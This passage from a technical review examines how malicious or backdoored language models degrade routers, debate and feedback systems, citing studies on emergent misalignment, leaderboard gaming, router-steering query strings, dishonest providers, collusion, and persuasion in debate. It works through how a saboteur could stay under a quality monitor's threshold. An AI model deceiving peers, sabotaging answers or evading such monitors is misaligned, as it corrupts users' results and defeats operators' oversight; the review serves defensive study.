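Other researchers would have counted that reply as a refusal. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer, whatever its tone, as compliance only if it has substantial content that helps with the unsafe request. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts soft deflections with no real content as refusals, and lists them among the cases where keyword matching most often fails.

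Keyword matching has agreed poorly with human judgment. On more than 4,000 replies labelled by people, Xie and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. Keyword matching reached 37.3%, while most language models fine-tuned for the task passed 80%. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), people identified 94 refusals among 200 replies, and keyword matching missed 41 of them, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. When it flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, so this kind of scoring makes models look more compliant than they are. CocoNot's patterns differ from those in these comparisons, so the size of the error may differ too.

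An error like this would cancel out if it affected honest and malicious models equally, but it probably doesn't. Reinforcement learning with inverted rewards changes a model's style, and a model that no longer apologises in the usual words will fail the test even when it gives no help. The steered model is a more extreme case. Its score of 0.3% alone suggests that it was willing to do almost everything it shouldn't, but if it mostly wrote nonsense, it should have scored among the safest models in the study, because Xie and colleagues count nonsense as a refusal.

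The scores from honest debate raise the same doubt. The single model that all five honest models descend from scored 0.531 on CocoNot, but the five scored only 0.298 when they debated. With the worst malicious model in the debate, the score fell further, to 0.200, a smaller drop. Feng and colleagues had also noticed that letting models refine their answers works badly on CocoNot. Several rounds of revision may weaken a refusal, or they may only remove the phrases that the scoring detects.

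The 22% drop may well reflect, at least in part, dangerous help from some of the malicious models, and the fine-tuned model's score of 0.060 is hard to explain by phrasing alone. But the published scores don't distinguish harmful compliance from odd wording and gibberish. Scoring the saved replies with a judge like the one in *SORRY-Bench* would be an easy way to check.

### Bad training in one subject, damage in another

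Emergent misalignment is the main reason to doubt that a model corrupted in one subject is safe to use for others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts after training on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity.

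The code itself does not seem to cause the broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the control experiment, in which most of the misalignment disappeared when the same vulnerable code was presented as material for a security course. One explanation is that the training strengthens a kind of bad character already latent in the model. In support, the paper identifies a pattern of activations that exists before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to an unmodified model produced misalignment that increased with the amount added, up to 45.4%, which also shows that activation steering can corrupt a model by degrees. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation still contested, with rival accounts attributing the misalignment to the intent that the data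 implies or to the training process.

To look for emergent misalignment in combined systems, Yang and colleagues replaced the malicious model trained for a test's own domain with models trained on bad answers from other domains. These models still lowered scores, though generally by less than the domain-matched model. The researchers call this a silver lining, and it is somewhat reassuring for operators, but the test doesn't isolate emergent misalignment very well.

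One difficulty is that the training data for "safety" consists of 6,000 examples of code with security holes and contains no unsafe advice. Any unsafe behaviour outside coding therefore has to transfer from one subject to another. The model's low CocoNot score could come from emergent misalignment, but Domingues and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without making it misaligned in general, sometimes even when the training data is harmless. They also fine-tuned eight open models on insecure code and found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually ask, although other behaviours did shift, particularly discrimination. Their training was lighter (one pass through the data instead of five) and they didn't test Qwen2.5-7B, so both results can be right.

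Another possible cause is that five passes of training on wrong maths made the model less competent in general, including at writing code. Domingues and colleagues warn that this kind of capability loss can be mistaken for misalignment. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. Yang and colleagues report no such control. The difference between incompetence and misalignment doesn't matter to an operator who only cares about accuracy, but it helps predict what the model will do next, because an incompetent model doesn't seek out opportunities to do harm.

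How far corruption spreads also depends heavily on the starting model. Domingues and colleagues measured the shift towards misaligned behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over thirteen kinds of bad training data, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's figure may reflect lost ability. Still, models vary so much that results from one family of 7-billion-parameter models can't establish that combined systems are robust to this kind of transfer.

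### A pool from several model families

All the models in the main experiments descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the findings could be specific to that model. To check this, Yang and colleagues tested two systems on GSM8k with a pool of five similarly sized models from the Qwen, Llama, Olmo, Tülu and Mistral families.

| Malicious model added | Graph-based router | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 0.737 |
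| Prompted | 0.791 | 0.673 |
| Steered | 0.430 | 0.541 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.431 | 0.779 |
| Reward inverted | 0.427 | 0.789 |

The scores fell in five of the eight cases. The researchers take this as evidence that the problem is not specific to one family, which is probably true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The largest change in the table is a gain of 22 percentage points, which occurred when the prompted model joined the router's pool. In the main experiments, adding the prompted model had lowered the router's GSM8k score by 22 points, from 0.738 to 0.518.

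The prompted model's own answers are very unlikely to explain the improvement, because it solved only 11% of these problems when tested alone. More likely, adding it as a candidate changed which honest models the router chose, and the new choices happened to be better. Some of the drops could be accidental in the same way. Three of the router's four scores are nearly identical, at about 0.43, although the malicious models behind them range from one that can't do maths at all to one that does it about as well as the original. A change in which model the router usually chooses seems a likelier explanation for this than three separate acts of sabotage.

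### Attackers the study leaves out

All four types of malicious model misbehave on ordinary questions, though not always on every one. None needs a trigger to misbehave, so the study doesn't measure how a backdoored model would affect a combined system.

Hidden behaviour can also arise without a deliberate backdoor. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost vanished. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the training on insecure code, the model again gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A developer could publish such a model in good faith after fixing everything the tests could find, and a router that sends it coding requests would then supply the trigger for misaligned answers.

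The malicious models also don't adapt to the pool they join. An adaptive model might work out which of its peers is least certain and lie only on the questions where that peer's answer decides the outcome. Language models can already keep up a deception over many turns when their goal calls for it. In an unrelated paper also called *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a social deception game and found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. A malicious model with that ability would be a much more serious threat than a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs gibberish.

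The researchers also leave out collusion. They later add more malicious models but don't train them to work together. Colluding models could agree on a wrong answer beforehand and support each other in a debate, which would make the answer look independently confirmed.

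## Routing: when the malicious model is chosen to answer

A router's choice is usually final. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design as a lightweight classifier that reads the query and calls a single model, so there is no second answer to compare with the first. A cascade is a partial exception because it checks an answer before accepting it, but a check that measures only confidence will accept a deliberately false answer given with high confidence.

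### How a router scores models

The simplest routers choose between an expensive strong model and a cheap weak one. A scoring function S estimates how much a query x needs the strong model, and the operator sets a threshold τ:

send x to the strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, otherwise to the weak one

A higher threshold sends fewer queries to the strong model and saves money.

A larger pool needs a router that can rank every model, and Yang and colleagues tested two kinds. Their language-model router is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, as described earlier, on results from a development set of practice questions to predict the best model for each question.

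The graph-based router represents tasks, queries and models as linked points. A small embedding model turns the text into lists of numbers, and a neural network passes information along the links, so records of similar past queries influence the prediction for a new one. The router picks the model with the best predicted result.

Both routers choose a model before any model has answered, and neither inspects a model's weights. They have in effect learned a track record for each model name. If someone replaces the model behind a name, the router applies the old model's record to the new one.

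### How often the routers chose a useless model

Yang and colleagues published the routers' scores but not how often each router picked the malicious model. Readers can estimate this using the steered model, because it got every GSM8k maths problem wrong when tested alone.

Let p be the share of queries that the router sends to the malicious model. Let B be the system's accuracy with honest models only, and M the malicious model's own accuracy. If nothing else about the routing changes, the new accuracy A is

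A = (1 − p)B + pM

and therefore

p = (B − A) / (B − M)

The graph-based router's score fell from 0.738 to 0.260 when the steered model joined the pool. If the steered model scored zero (M = 0), the share of problems sent to it was p = 0.478 / 0.738, or about 65%. The language-model router's score fell from 0.576 to 0.420, which gives a share of about 27%. An even split among six models would have been 17%, so both routers seem to have sent the steered model more than an even share of the problems, even though it couldn't do maths.

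The same calculation works for eight of the other nine tests. (It fails on IFBench, where the steered model scored higher alone than either router did with honest models.)

| Test | Implied share, language-model router | Implied share, graph-based router |
|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 28% | 73% |
| SafetyBench | 32% | 1% |
| GSM8k | 27% | 65% |
| NLGraph | 0% | 0% |
| MMLU-redux | 31% | 9% |
| TruthfulQA | 4% | 35% |
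| HumanEval | 6% | 33% |
| DS-1000 | 21% | 46% |
| IFEval | 32% | 23% |

The average is 20% for the language-model router and 32% for the graph-based one. By this estimate, the language-model router was slightly worse than random choice at avoiding a broken model.

These shares are rough because the formula assumes that the malicious model receives a representative sample of the queries and that the router divides the rest among the honest models as before. The second assumption clearly fails in some cases. Adding the prompted model to the graph-based router's pool lowered the router's CocoNot score from 0.613 to 0.302. The prompted model scores 0.588 on that test by itself, so even sending it every query would not have lowered the score that far. Adding the inverted-reward model raised the same router's SafetyBench score from 0.515 to 0.777, although that model scores only 0.377 by itself,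 so the router must have changed how it used the honest models.

The only firm upper limit on the steered model's share of GSM8k questions is the system's error rate, because all of that model's answers were wrong. The error rate was 74% for the graph-based router and 58% for the other. The true share could be well below the estimate. For example, if accuracy had dropped to 0.5 when the graph-based router chose an honest model, a share of 48% would explain the result.

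### The measured damage

Malicious models did more damage in routing than at any other level of combination in the study. Yang and colleagues report an average drop of 13.8%, with maximum drops of 21.72% for the language-model router and 34.99% for the graph-based one. These maximums are slightly larger than the damage from any single malicious model in the paper's table of scores. The worst, the steered model, lowered the total score across the ten tests by 19% and 33% respectively. Taking the lowest score on each test, whichever malicious model caused it, gives drops of 22.5% and 35.2%. The published maximums therefore seem closer to what an attacker could do by choosing the most harmful model for each test.

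Adding a malicious model to a router lowered scores in 56 of 80 comparisons, raised them in 22 and left them unchanged in two. The prompted model accounts for 13 of the 22 improvements, which is unsurprising because it was nearly as good as the original.

The two routers failed on different tests. With the steered model in the pool, the language-model router lost 25 percentage points on SafetyBench, while the graph-based router lost less than one. On HumanEval, the graph-based router lost 21 points and the language-model router lost six. An operator who measured one router on one test could easily misjudge the risk.

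### Why pick a model that scores zero?

A router trained on past scores should learn to avoid a model that never gets a maths problem right. The routers may not have learned this because the malicious model was missing when the researchers trained them. The paper says that the language-model router learned from the development set, but doesn't say which models were in the pool then. The public documentation for *MoCo*, the software library that the study used, doesn't settle the question either.

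The results suggest that the malicious model was in the pool during router training. A language-model router trained to choose among five models is unlikely to name a sixth, and its choices among the five should stay the same. Yet the paper includes examples of both routers picking malicious models, and the odd results on CocoNot and SafetyBench look like they came from a graph-based router that the researchers retrained with a different pool.

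If so, the steered model may have benefited from ties. When no model solves a practice problem, they all score zero, and the "best" one depends on how the software breaks the tie. A router trained on these results could learn to send hard-looking problems to the steered model, including some that an honest model would have solved. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't describe its tie-breaking rule.

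Too little training data may also have contributed. The development set had 24 problems for HumanEval, 41 for IFEval and 200 for GSM8k, which is not much for learning the strengths of six models. But the graph-based router did worst on CocoNot, which had 1,000.

The researchers may also have scored the steered model before switching the steering on, in which case it would have looked like an ordinary Qwen model and a reasonable choice. This can't explain why the inverted-reward model was chosen, because its faults are in its weights. That model failed every HumanEval problem when tested alone, yet the graph-based router's drop from 0.643 to 0.364 implies that it received 43% of them.

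The routers sometimes made strange choices even without a malicious model. For the cookie problem described earlier, the language-model router first picked the Python specialist over the maths specialist, though the Python specialist did answer correctly. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from poor routing rather than effective sabotage. If the researchers kept their logs, they could find out how much by counting which model answered each question.

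### Good scores first, bad answers later

A better router would reject the steered model, but it would still send queries to a malicious model that does well on the practice questions. The backdoored models described earlier are examples.

Attackers can also train a model to do well on the tests used to rank it. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training a model to have a hidden harmful behaviour while remaining generally useful and ranking high on a leaderboard. The method can use the test questions that many leaderboards publish. The paper reports high rankings for models with hidden behaviours in four areas, including text generation. A router trained on the same public questions would presumably be as easy to fool as the leaderboard. Keeping the questions private would stop a model from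 memorising the answers but would be very unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

A malicious provider that runs the model on its own servers doesn't need a backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which studies how customers could audit such providers, notes that the provider can alter selected answers on their way to the customer.

The overall value of p can understate how much control a malicious specialist has. Suppose 5% of a system's queries concern law, and the router sends all of them to one model because it scored best on legal questions. If that model turns malicious, the system's overall accuracy falls by at most five percentage points, even if every legal answer is wrong. Better routing increases a malicious specialist's control, because a router that reliably recognises specialists sends each one nearly all the queries in its subject.

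Retraining the router may not fix the problem. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can arise when a router learns from its own past decisions. If the router keeps sending one type of query to a model that handles it badly, the new training data contain few examples of another model doing better. An operator can break the loop by also sending a random sample of queries to other models and comparing the answers.

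### Queries that mislead the router

An attacker who can change the query may be able to choose which model answers it. Shafran and colleagues found short strings that made routers send almost any query to the strong model. The strings worked on routers the attacker had never seen, including commercial ones, and didn't reduce the quality of the strong model's answers. This attack mostly costs the operator money. An attack that sends queries to a weaker model matters more for safety.

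In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang and colleagues tried to push queries in both directions on four open-source routers that chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B. They set the threshold so that each model normally received half the queries. Pushing queries towards the strong model was easier, and an attacker who could see the router's scores succeeded at this more than 85% of the time in most cases. Pushing queries towards the weak model usually worked less than 60% of the time, though this varied a lot between routers.

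The router most easily pushed toward the weak model used matrix factorisation, which uses compact numerical profiles of a model and a query to predict how well the model will answer. Under attack, it sent 97.4% of GSM8k problems to the weak model, and its score fell from 38.0 to 15.1. On a set of harmful requests, the share that received a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. A router based on a fine-tuned Llama model was barely affected by the same type of attack on GSM8k. The researchers think adding strange text makes a query look more complex, which makes it harder to steer the query to the weak model.

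These results also allow a check on the formula for p, because Zhang and colleagues counted how many queries each model received. GPT-4o alone scored 58 on the GSM8k problems and Mixtral scored 14. With 97.4% going to Mixtral, the formula predicts

0.026 × 58 + 0.974 × 14 = 15.1

which is exactly the measured score. For the other routers and attacks on GSM8k, the prediction is usually within a few points. The formula works well here because the attack changes only the query and leaves the router and the pool alone.

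Mixtral was honest in this experiment. If an attacker controlled the weak model and made it fail every problem, the score under the same routing would be about 1.5. Neither study tested a misleading query together with a malicious model, but combining them would remove the attacker's main difficulty, which is getting the router to pick the malicious model.

The two papers that discuss plain instructions to the router seem to disagree. Shafran and colleagues found that telling a router to treat a query as complex did not work well, while *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* treats such instructions as a real danger. Both can be right, because the routers that Shafran and colleagues tested were trained scoring functions, which had not learned to follow instructions, whereas a general-purpose language model used as a router might follow them. *Smart Model Routing*,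 the newer paper, recommends basing the decision on information that the application controls, such as the declared task type, instead of giving untrusted text to a router that can relax its own rules.

Filtering out odd-looking text is not a reliable defence, because Shafran and colleagues could make their strings more fluent without losing the effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that compares each query with four normal ones and takes a majority vote. It detected more than 99% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average, but about 4% of the truly complex ones. The test attacks were made with the same three methods as the training attacks. When the researchers optimised new attacks against the detector, up to 32% succeeded if the attacker had full access to the router, and none succeeded if the attacker could see only the scores. The detector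 examines queries, so it offers no protection when an ordinary query leads the router to a malicious model.

### Dishonest providers in routing markets

Some proposed systems let outside providers compete for each query, and a few ask providers to rate their own models. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026), each provider submits its predicted chance of success along with its cost. Providers know their models better than a central router does, and the router no longer has to evaluate every new model. The mechanism allows for noise in the predictions and in the evaluation of the answers. A malicious provider poses a different problem, because its predictions are deliberately wrong.

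Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a router that accepts such claims without checking them. Three of ten providers exaggerated their quality enough to rank above all the honest ones. The router then sent every task to an exaggerator, raising p in the earlier formula to 100%. Average quality was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice and 0.95 when the router used each provider's true quality.

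Believing providers' claims about quality was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of the simulation's 36 versions, mostly those where at least 30% of the providers were dishonest and their exaggeration was moderate or large. In a trial with three versions of Claude, routing by claimed quality also did worse than random choice, with average scores of 8.90 and 9.30 out of 10. The trial adds little evidence, because it used only ten tasks and routing by verified quality scored no better than random choice. The simulation makes a good case for verifying claims but does not show how to do it, and Prakash lists the lack of a working verification system among the limitations.

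Other market designs use payments to reward honesty. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets payments so that each provider earns the most by reporting its true cost. That prevents overcharging, but a provider can report its costs truthfully and still return bad answers.

The platform in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) grades every answer from 0 to 1 and keeps a running average for each provider. Among the providers that meet a minimum quality, it favours the lowest bid, with some allowance for providers it has tried less often. The winner's payment depends only on the other bids, so any extra queries a provider wins by bidding below cost lose money, which discourages a provider that wants a profit. A saboteur willing to take a loss could bid zero, win nearly every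 query while it meets the minimum quality, and collect roughly what the next cheapest provider would have charged.

The running average also reacts slowly, because the platform treats each provider's quality as fixed. Suppose a provider averages 0.9 over 1,000 answers, the minimum is 0.7, and from then on every answer scores zero. The average stays at or above the minimum for another

1,000 × (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.7 ≈ 286 answers

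The platform also adds a margin for statistical error to avoid excluding good providers by accident. With five providers and a 5% error level, the margin extends the run to about 460 bad answers. A saboteur that ruined only 22% of its answers could continue indefinitely and still average 0.7.

An average over recent answers would react faster to a sudden change, but it would still miss a model that sabotages its answers only rarely. Both versions also depend on grading the answers correctly, which is feasible for maths problems with known solutions but much harder for the open-ended questions people usually send to a router.

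## Debate and feedback: how one model talks the others out of correct answers

A router can send a question to a malicious model, which then writes the whole answer. In a debate, a malicious model has to change the other participants' answers or tip a close vote. Honest models often ignore it, so the average damage is smaller than in routing. But the damage varies a great deal with the models involved, and in one carefully measured case a single malicious model halved the accuracy of the honest ones.

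### One round, step by step

Suppose three models debate a maths problem and one of them is malicious. In round 0, each model answers alone. The software then copies each response, usually including its reasoning, into the prompts of the other two models. In round 1, each model reads the question and all three responses, then writes a new response. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and then the system takes a majority vote or has a model summarise the result. In feedback methods, a model's peers comment on its draft instead of offering their own answers, and the model then revises it.

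At the copying step, the honest models receive the malicious model's text and it receives theirs, so from round 1 onwards it can rebut their specific arguments. If one honest model adopts the wrong answer, its next response repeats that answer, and the remaining honest model receives it from two peers, one of them honest. The malicious model never has to revise its answer, and it keeps its own vote at the end.

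An honest model's new answer is often set before the model writes any reasoning. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer immediately after reading their peers' responses. In 65.4% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one, compared with 22.3% when the model reconsidered without seeing any peers' responses. Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% with peers, 35.4% without) and Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% with, 12.6% without) showed the same pattern.

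All the models in those debates were honest, but the result also matters for auditing transcripts of debates that include a malicious model. When an honest model explains why it now agrees with a malicious peer, it may be justifying a switch it has already made, so the explanation is weak evidence that it checked the peer's argument.

### Small average losses, large swings

*Among Us*, by Yang and colleagues, reports worst average drops in score of 4.79% for debate and 7.08% for feedback, far below those for the two routers. Its table of scores gives the same figure for feedback but 6.2% for debate. In that table, the fine-tuned models caused the worst drop in both systems.

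The steered model, which had done the most harm in routing, lowered the total scores of these two systems by only about 3%. This makes sense if it mostly wrote nonsense, because debating models can disregard nonsense, while a router that picks the steered model passes its answer to the user. The fine-tuned models gave plausible wrong answers, which are harder to dismiss.

Adding a malicious model raised the score almost as often as it lowered it. In debate, 18 of 40 scores rose, 21 fell and one stayed the same. In feedback, 20 rose and 20 fell. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow formal instructions, rose in all eight comparisons. Some of these gains probably occurred because the honest systems did so badly. Feedback among the five honest models scored 0.220 on IFEval, while a single unaltered Qwen model scored 0.580, so almost any change might have helped. The models also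 sampled their answers with some randomness, so small changes in either direction mean little.

Other losses were too large or too consistent to dismiss. All four kinds of malicious model lowered the debate score on HumanEval, the programming test, by 9 to 13 percentage points. The prompted model does little harm on average, but it caused the largest single drop. When it joined the feedback system, the score on grade-school maths fell from 0.667 to 0.383.

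### Counting harmful revisions

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) followed the honest models' answers from round to round. This shows whether those models abandoned correct answers or were outvoted, which a final score does not. Each debate had three models and five rounds, counting round 0. The researchers started with three copies of one model, then replaced one copy with a model from another family. The replacement was honest in one version of the experiment and malicious in the other.

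The two versions of the replacement differed only in their instructions. For each problem, the researchers altered the correct answer to produce a plausible wrong one. They told the malicious model to commit to that answer, give brief reasoning and express no doubt. The main test was MATH-hard, a set of 262 difficult competition problems. The researchers ran every debate three times.

Let N be the number of honest answers that the researchers could compare between round 0 and round 1. Let K be the number that changed, and H the number that changed to a wrong answer. Then

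revision rate = K / N

harmful-revision rate = H / K

A third measure, the flip rate, covers the whole debate. Let C₀ be the number of problems that all the honest models got right in round 0, and C₁ the number of those that they all still had right at the end:

flip rate = (C₀ − C₁) / C₀

The table gives the main results. The outside model on MATH-hard is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

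| Honest models and test | Third model | Revision rate | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | Another copy | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| | Malicious gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | Another copy | 17.9% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
| | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 20.6% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
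| | Malicious gpt-oss-120b | 18.4% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | Another copy | 38.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| | Honest Gemma 2B | 42.9% | 74.9% | 43.7% |
| | Malicious Gemma 2B | 48.6% | 86.8% | 33.2% |

The Llama-3.1-70B panel shows by far the largest effects. Its accuracy was about 44% before any debate. Accuracy fell slightly when three copies debated one another, rose to 71% with an honest outside model, and fell to 22% with a malicious one. With the malicious model, accuracy fell to 34% after the first exchange and 24% after the second, then levelled off.

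The 71% almost certainly excludes gpt-oss-120b's own answers. Including them would make the result much less impressive. In the panel with the honest outsider, accuracy in round 0 was 43.8%, close to the uniform panel's 44.3%, and a strong third model would have raised it. The GSM8K counts also suggest that only two models were scored. With 1,319 problems and three runs, two models give 7,914 comparisons and three give 11,871, and the panel with the honest outsider had 7,908 valid ones. The gain therefore almost certainly came from the two original Llama models changing their own answers.

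It is less clear that diversity caused the gain. gpt-oss-120b is newer and much better at maths than Llama-3.1-70B, so the Llama models may have just copied a stronger model's answers. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to test a model from another family that was no better than the Llama models, or a stronger model from the Llama family.

The harmful-revision rate counts a change from one wrong answer to another as harmful. In the uniform Llama panel, 11.0% of all answers changed to a wrong one in the first exchange and 1.3% changed to the right one. If all the harmful changes had started from correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by nearly ten percentage points. It fell by about two, so most of the harmful changes seem to have replaced one wrong answer with another.

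The same measure shows almost none of the damage from the malicious outsider. The harmful-revision rate rose only from 89.1% to 90.0%, because nearly all changes in the uniform panel were already harmful. But with the outsider present, the honest models changed their answers more than three times as often, and harmful changes rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all answers.

### Is an unknown model worth adding?

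An operator who is thinking of adding an outside model has to weigh the gain if it is honest against the loss if it isn't. Nilayam and colleagues turn this into a break-even probability. Call the improvement from an honest outsider the bonus and the deterioration from a malicious one the penalty, both measured against the uniform panel. If the outsider is malicious with probability q, adding it helps on average when

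(1 − q) × bonus > q × penalty

which means that q must be below

q* = bonus / (bonus + penalty)

For the Llama-3.1-70B panel, the harmful-revision rate gives a bonus of 53.9 points and a penalty of 0.9, so q* is 98.4%. Taken literally, this threshold means the operator should add a model even if it is almost certainly malicious.

Final accuracy gives very different advice. The bonus is 71.1 − 41.8 = 29.3 points and the penalty is 41.8 − 21.8 = 20.0, so

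q* = 29.3 / 49.3 ≈ 59%

| Honest models and test | q* from harmful revisions | q* from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 98.4% | 59% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | 87.6% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 76.5% | 34% |

Accuracy seems the better guide for most operators, because users care whether the answer is right, not what share of the revisions were bad. The 96% for gpt-4.1 could easily change, since it depends on a penalty of only 0.3 points. Even 34% is well above the chance that a model from a reputable source is malicious, so the case for adding an honest-looking outsider is still mostly sound.

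The case for debate is weaker if errors do more harm than correct answers do good, as Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge. If each point of accuracy lost matters five times as much as a point gained, q* falls to about 23% for the Llama-3.1-70B panel and 9% for the small models. These thresholds apply only to the attack in the experiment. A malicious model that argued better, or behaved well until an important question came up, would cause a different accuracy penalty and so change the thresholds.

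### An honest outsider in a compromised panel

Using different models can also protect a panel that already contains a malicious one. Nilayam and colleagues started with three copies of the same model, made one malicious, and then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. The flip rate fell in all three settings, including one with SciBench, a set of university-level science problems.

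| Honest models and test | All honest copies | One copy malicious | One copy malicious, one honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| gpt-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| gpt-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The drop from 31% to 6% overstates the protection, because the two figures describe different honest models. The 31% is the chance that at least one of two Llama models ends up wrong. The 6% covers one Llama model and gpt-oss-120b, which is probably harder to mislead. If the two Llama models had flipped independently, each would have done so with a probability f that satisfies

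1 − (1 − f)² = 0.308

which gives f ≈ 17%. If they had always flipped together, f would be 31%. Without any protection, a panel with one Llama model should therefore have had a flip rate of at least about 17%, even if gpt-oss-120b never flipped. The measured 6% is well below that, so the outsider probably did help the remaining Llama model keep its correct answers. A flip rate for that model alone would settle the matter.

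With gpt-4.1 on MATH-hard, a malicious model changed which answers were correct but not how many. The honest models finished with 1,173 correct answers both with and without it. In 78 cases they were right only without the malicious model, and in another 78 they were right only with it. In some of these cases, the malicious model stopped the others from recovering from an error. In others, its presence seems to have kept them from changing a correct answer to a wrong one, which the three honest copies did surprisingly often.

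### Which panels hold out

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, had already found large differences between models. Each debate had three rounds and three models, one of which was told to defend an assigned wrong answer and reminded every round to stick to it. The questions came from four tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. In panels of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points over the debate, and agreement with the malicious model rose by 28 to 40 points. In panels of GPT-4o, accuracy changed by between −6 and +9 points, and agreement with the malicious model fell on all four tests. Each panel appears to have used one model for every role, so GPT-4o may have been hard to persuade, bad at persuading, or both.

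To strengthen the attack, the researchers also had the malicious model write several arguments and let another model choose the most convincing. On the misconceptions test, this changed GPT-4o's result from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5.0, and increased GPT-3.5's loss from 25.6 to 32.4. Giving the malicious model background documents on the topic made little difference to accuracy, but in the GPT-4o panels it turned a 10-point fall in agreement with the malicious model into a 2.5-point rise. The honest models didn't recover when the debate ran for up to nine rounds, and warning them that one participant might be malicious helped only some of them.

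In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions. One malicious model lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. They also found that choosing among several arguments or looking up documents could strengthen the attack. Even poor documents helped the attack by making a flawed argument seem more credible.

Adding more honest models gives some protection against a malicious one. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, grouped one malicious model with one to five honest ones and measured the change in accuracy over three rounds. With one honest model, accuracy fell by 58 points for LLaMA-3.3-70B and 52 for GPT-4.1-mini. With five, it fell by 6 and 8 points, respectively. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, lost only 14 points when it faced the malicious model alone. These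 results are more encouraging than those of Amayuelas and colleagues, who found that larger panels started with higher accuracy but lost a similar amount during the debate.

Wrong answers spread most easily when models spoke in turn and each read what the previous speaker had written, and least when all the models responded simultaneously to the previous round. The malicious model also did less damage when the researchers kept it out of the debate until the honest models had agreed. In one debate, it misled an honest model, which returned to the correct answer after seeing that most of the others still held it.

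### Persuasion or conformity?

That last case suggests that models sometimes follow the group whatever its arguments are. The two main explanations for an honest model giving up a correct answer are persuasion, in which the malicious model's argument makes the wrong answer look better, and conformity, in which the honest model moves towards its peers' answers regardless of their reasons. Conformity can be reasonable, because a peer's answer is evidence if the peer is usually right.

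The two explanations differ on whether a lone malicious model can win over honest models that start out unanimous. It can if arguments sway them. If models respond only to how many others hold each answer, honest models that agree will reinforce one another, and a lone opponent can succeed only when they are already divided.

Models change some of their answers without any influence from peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any peers. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the model saw only what the others had chosen, and another 15% changed only when it also saw their reasoning. Of the switches made after seeing only the others' answers, 349 went from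 wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

A second experiment by the same team is closer to an attack. A single peer presented a wrong answer in different ways. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer just stated it, and in 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible argument specific to the question. Such arguments also raised adoption in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 20.0% to 37.2%) and Qwen3-Plus (from 23.4% to 54.4%). Generic text that didn't address the problem raised adoption in GPT-4o but lowered it in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

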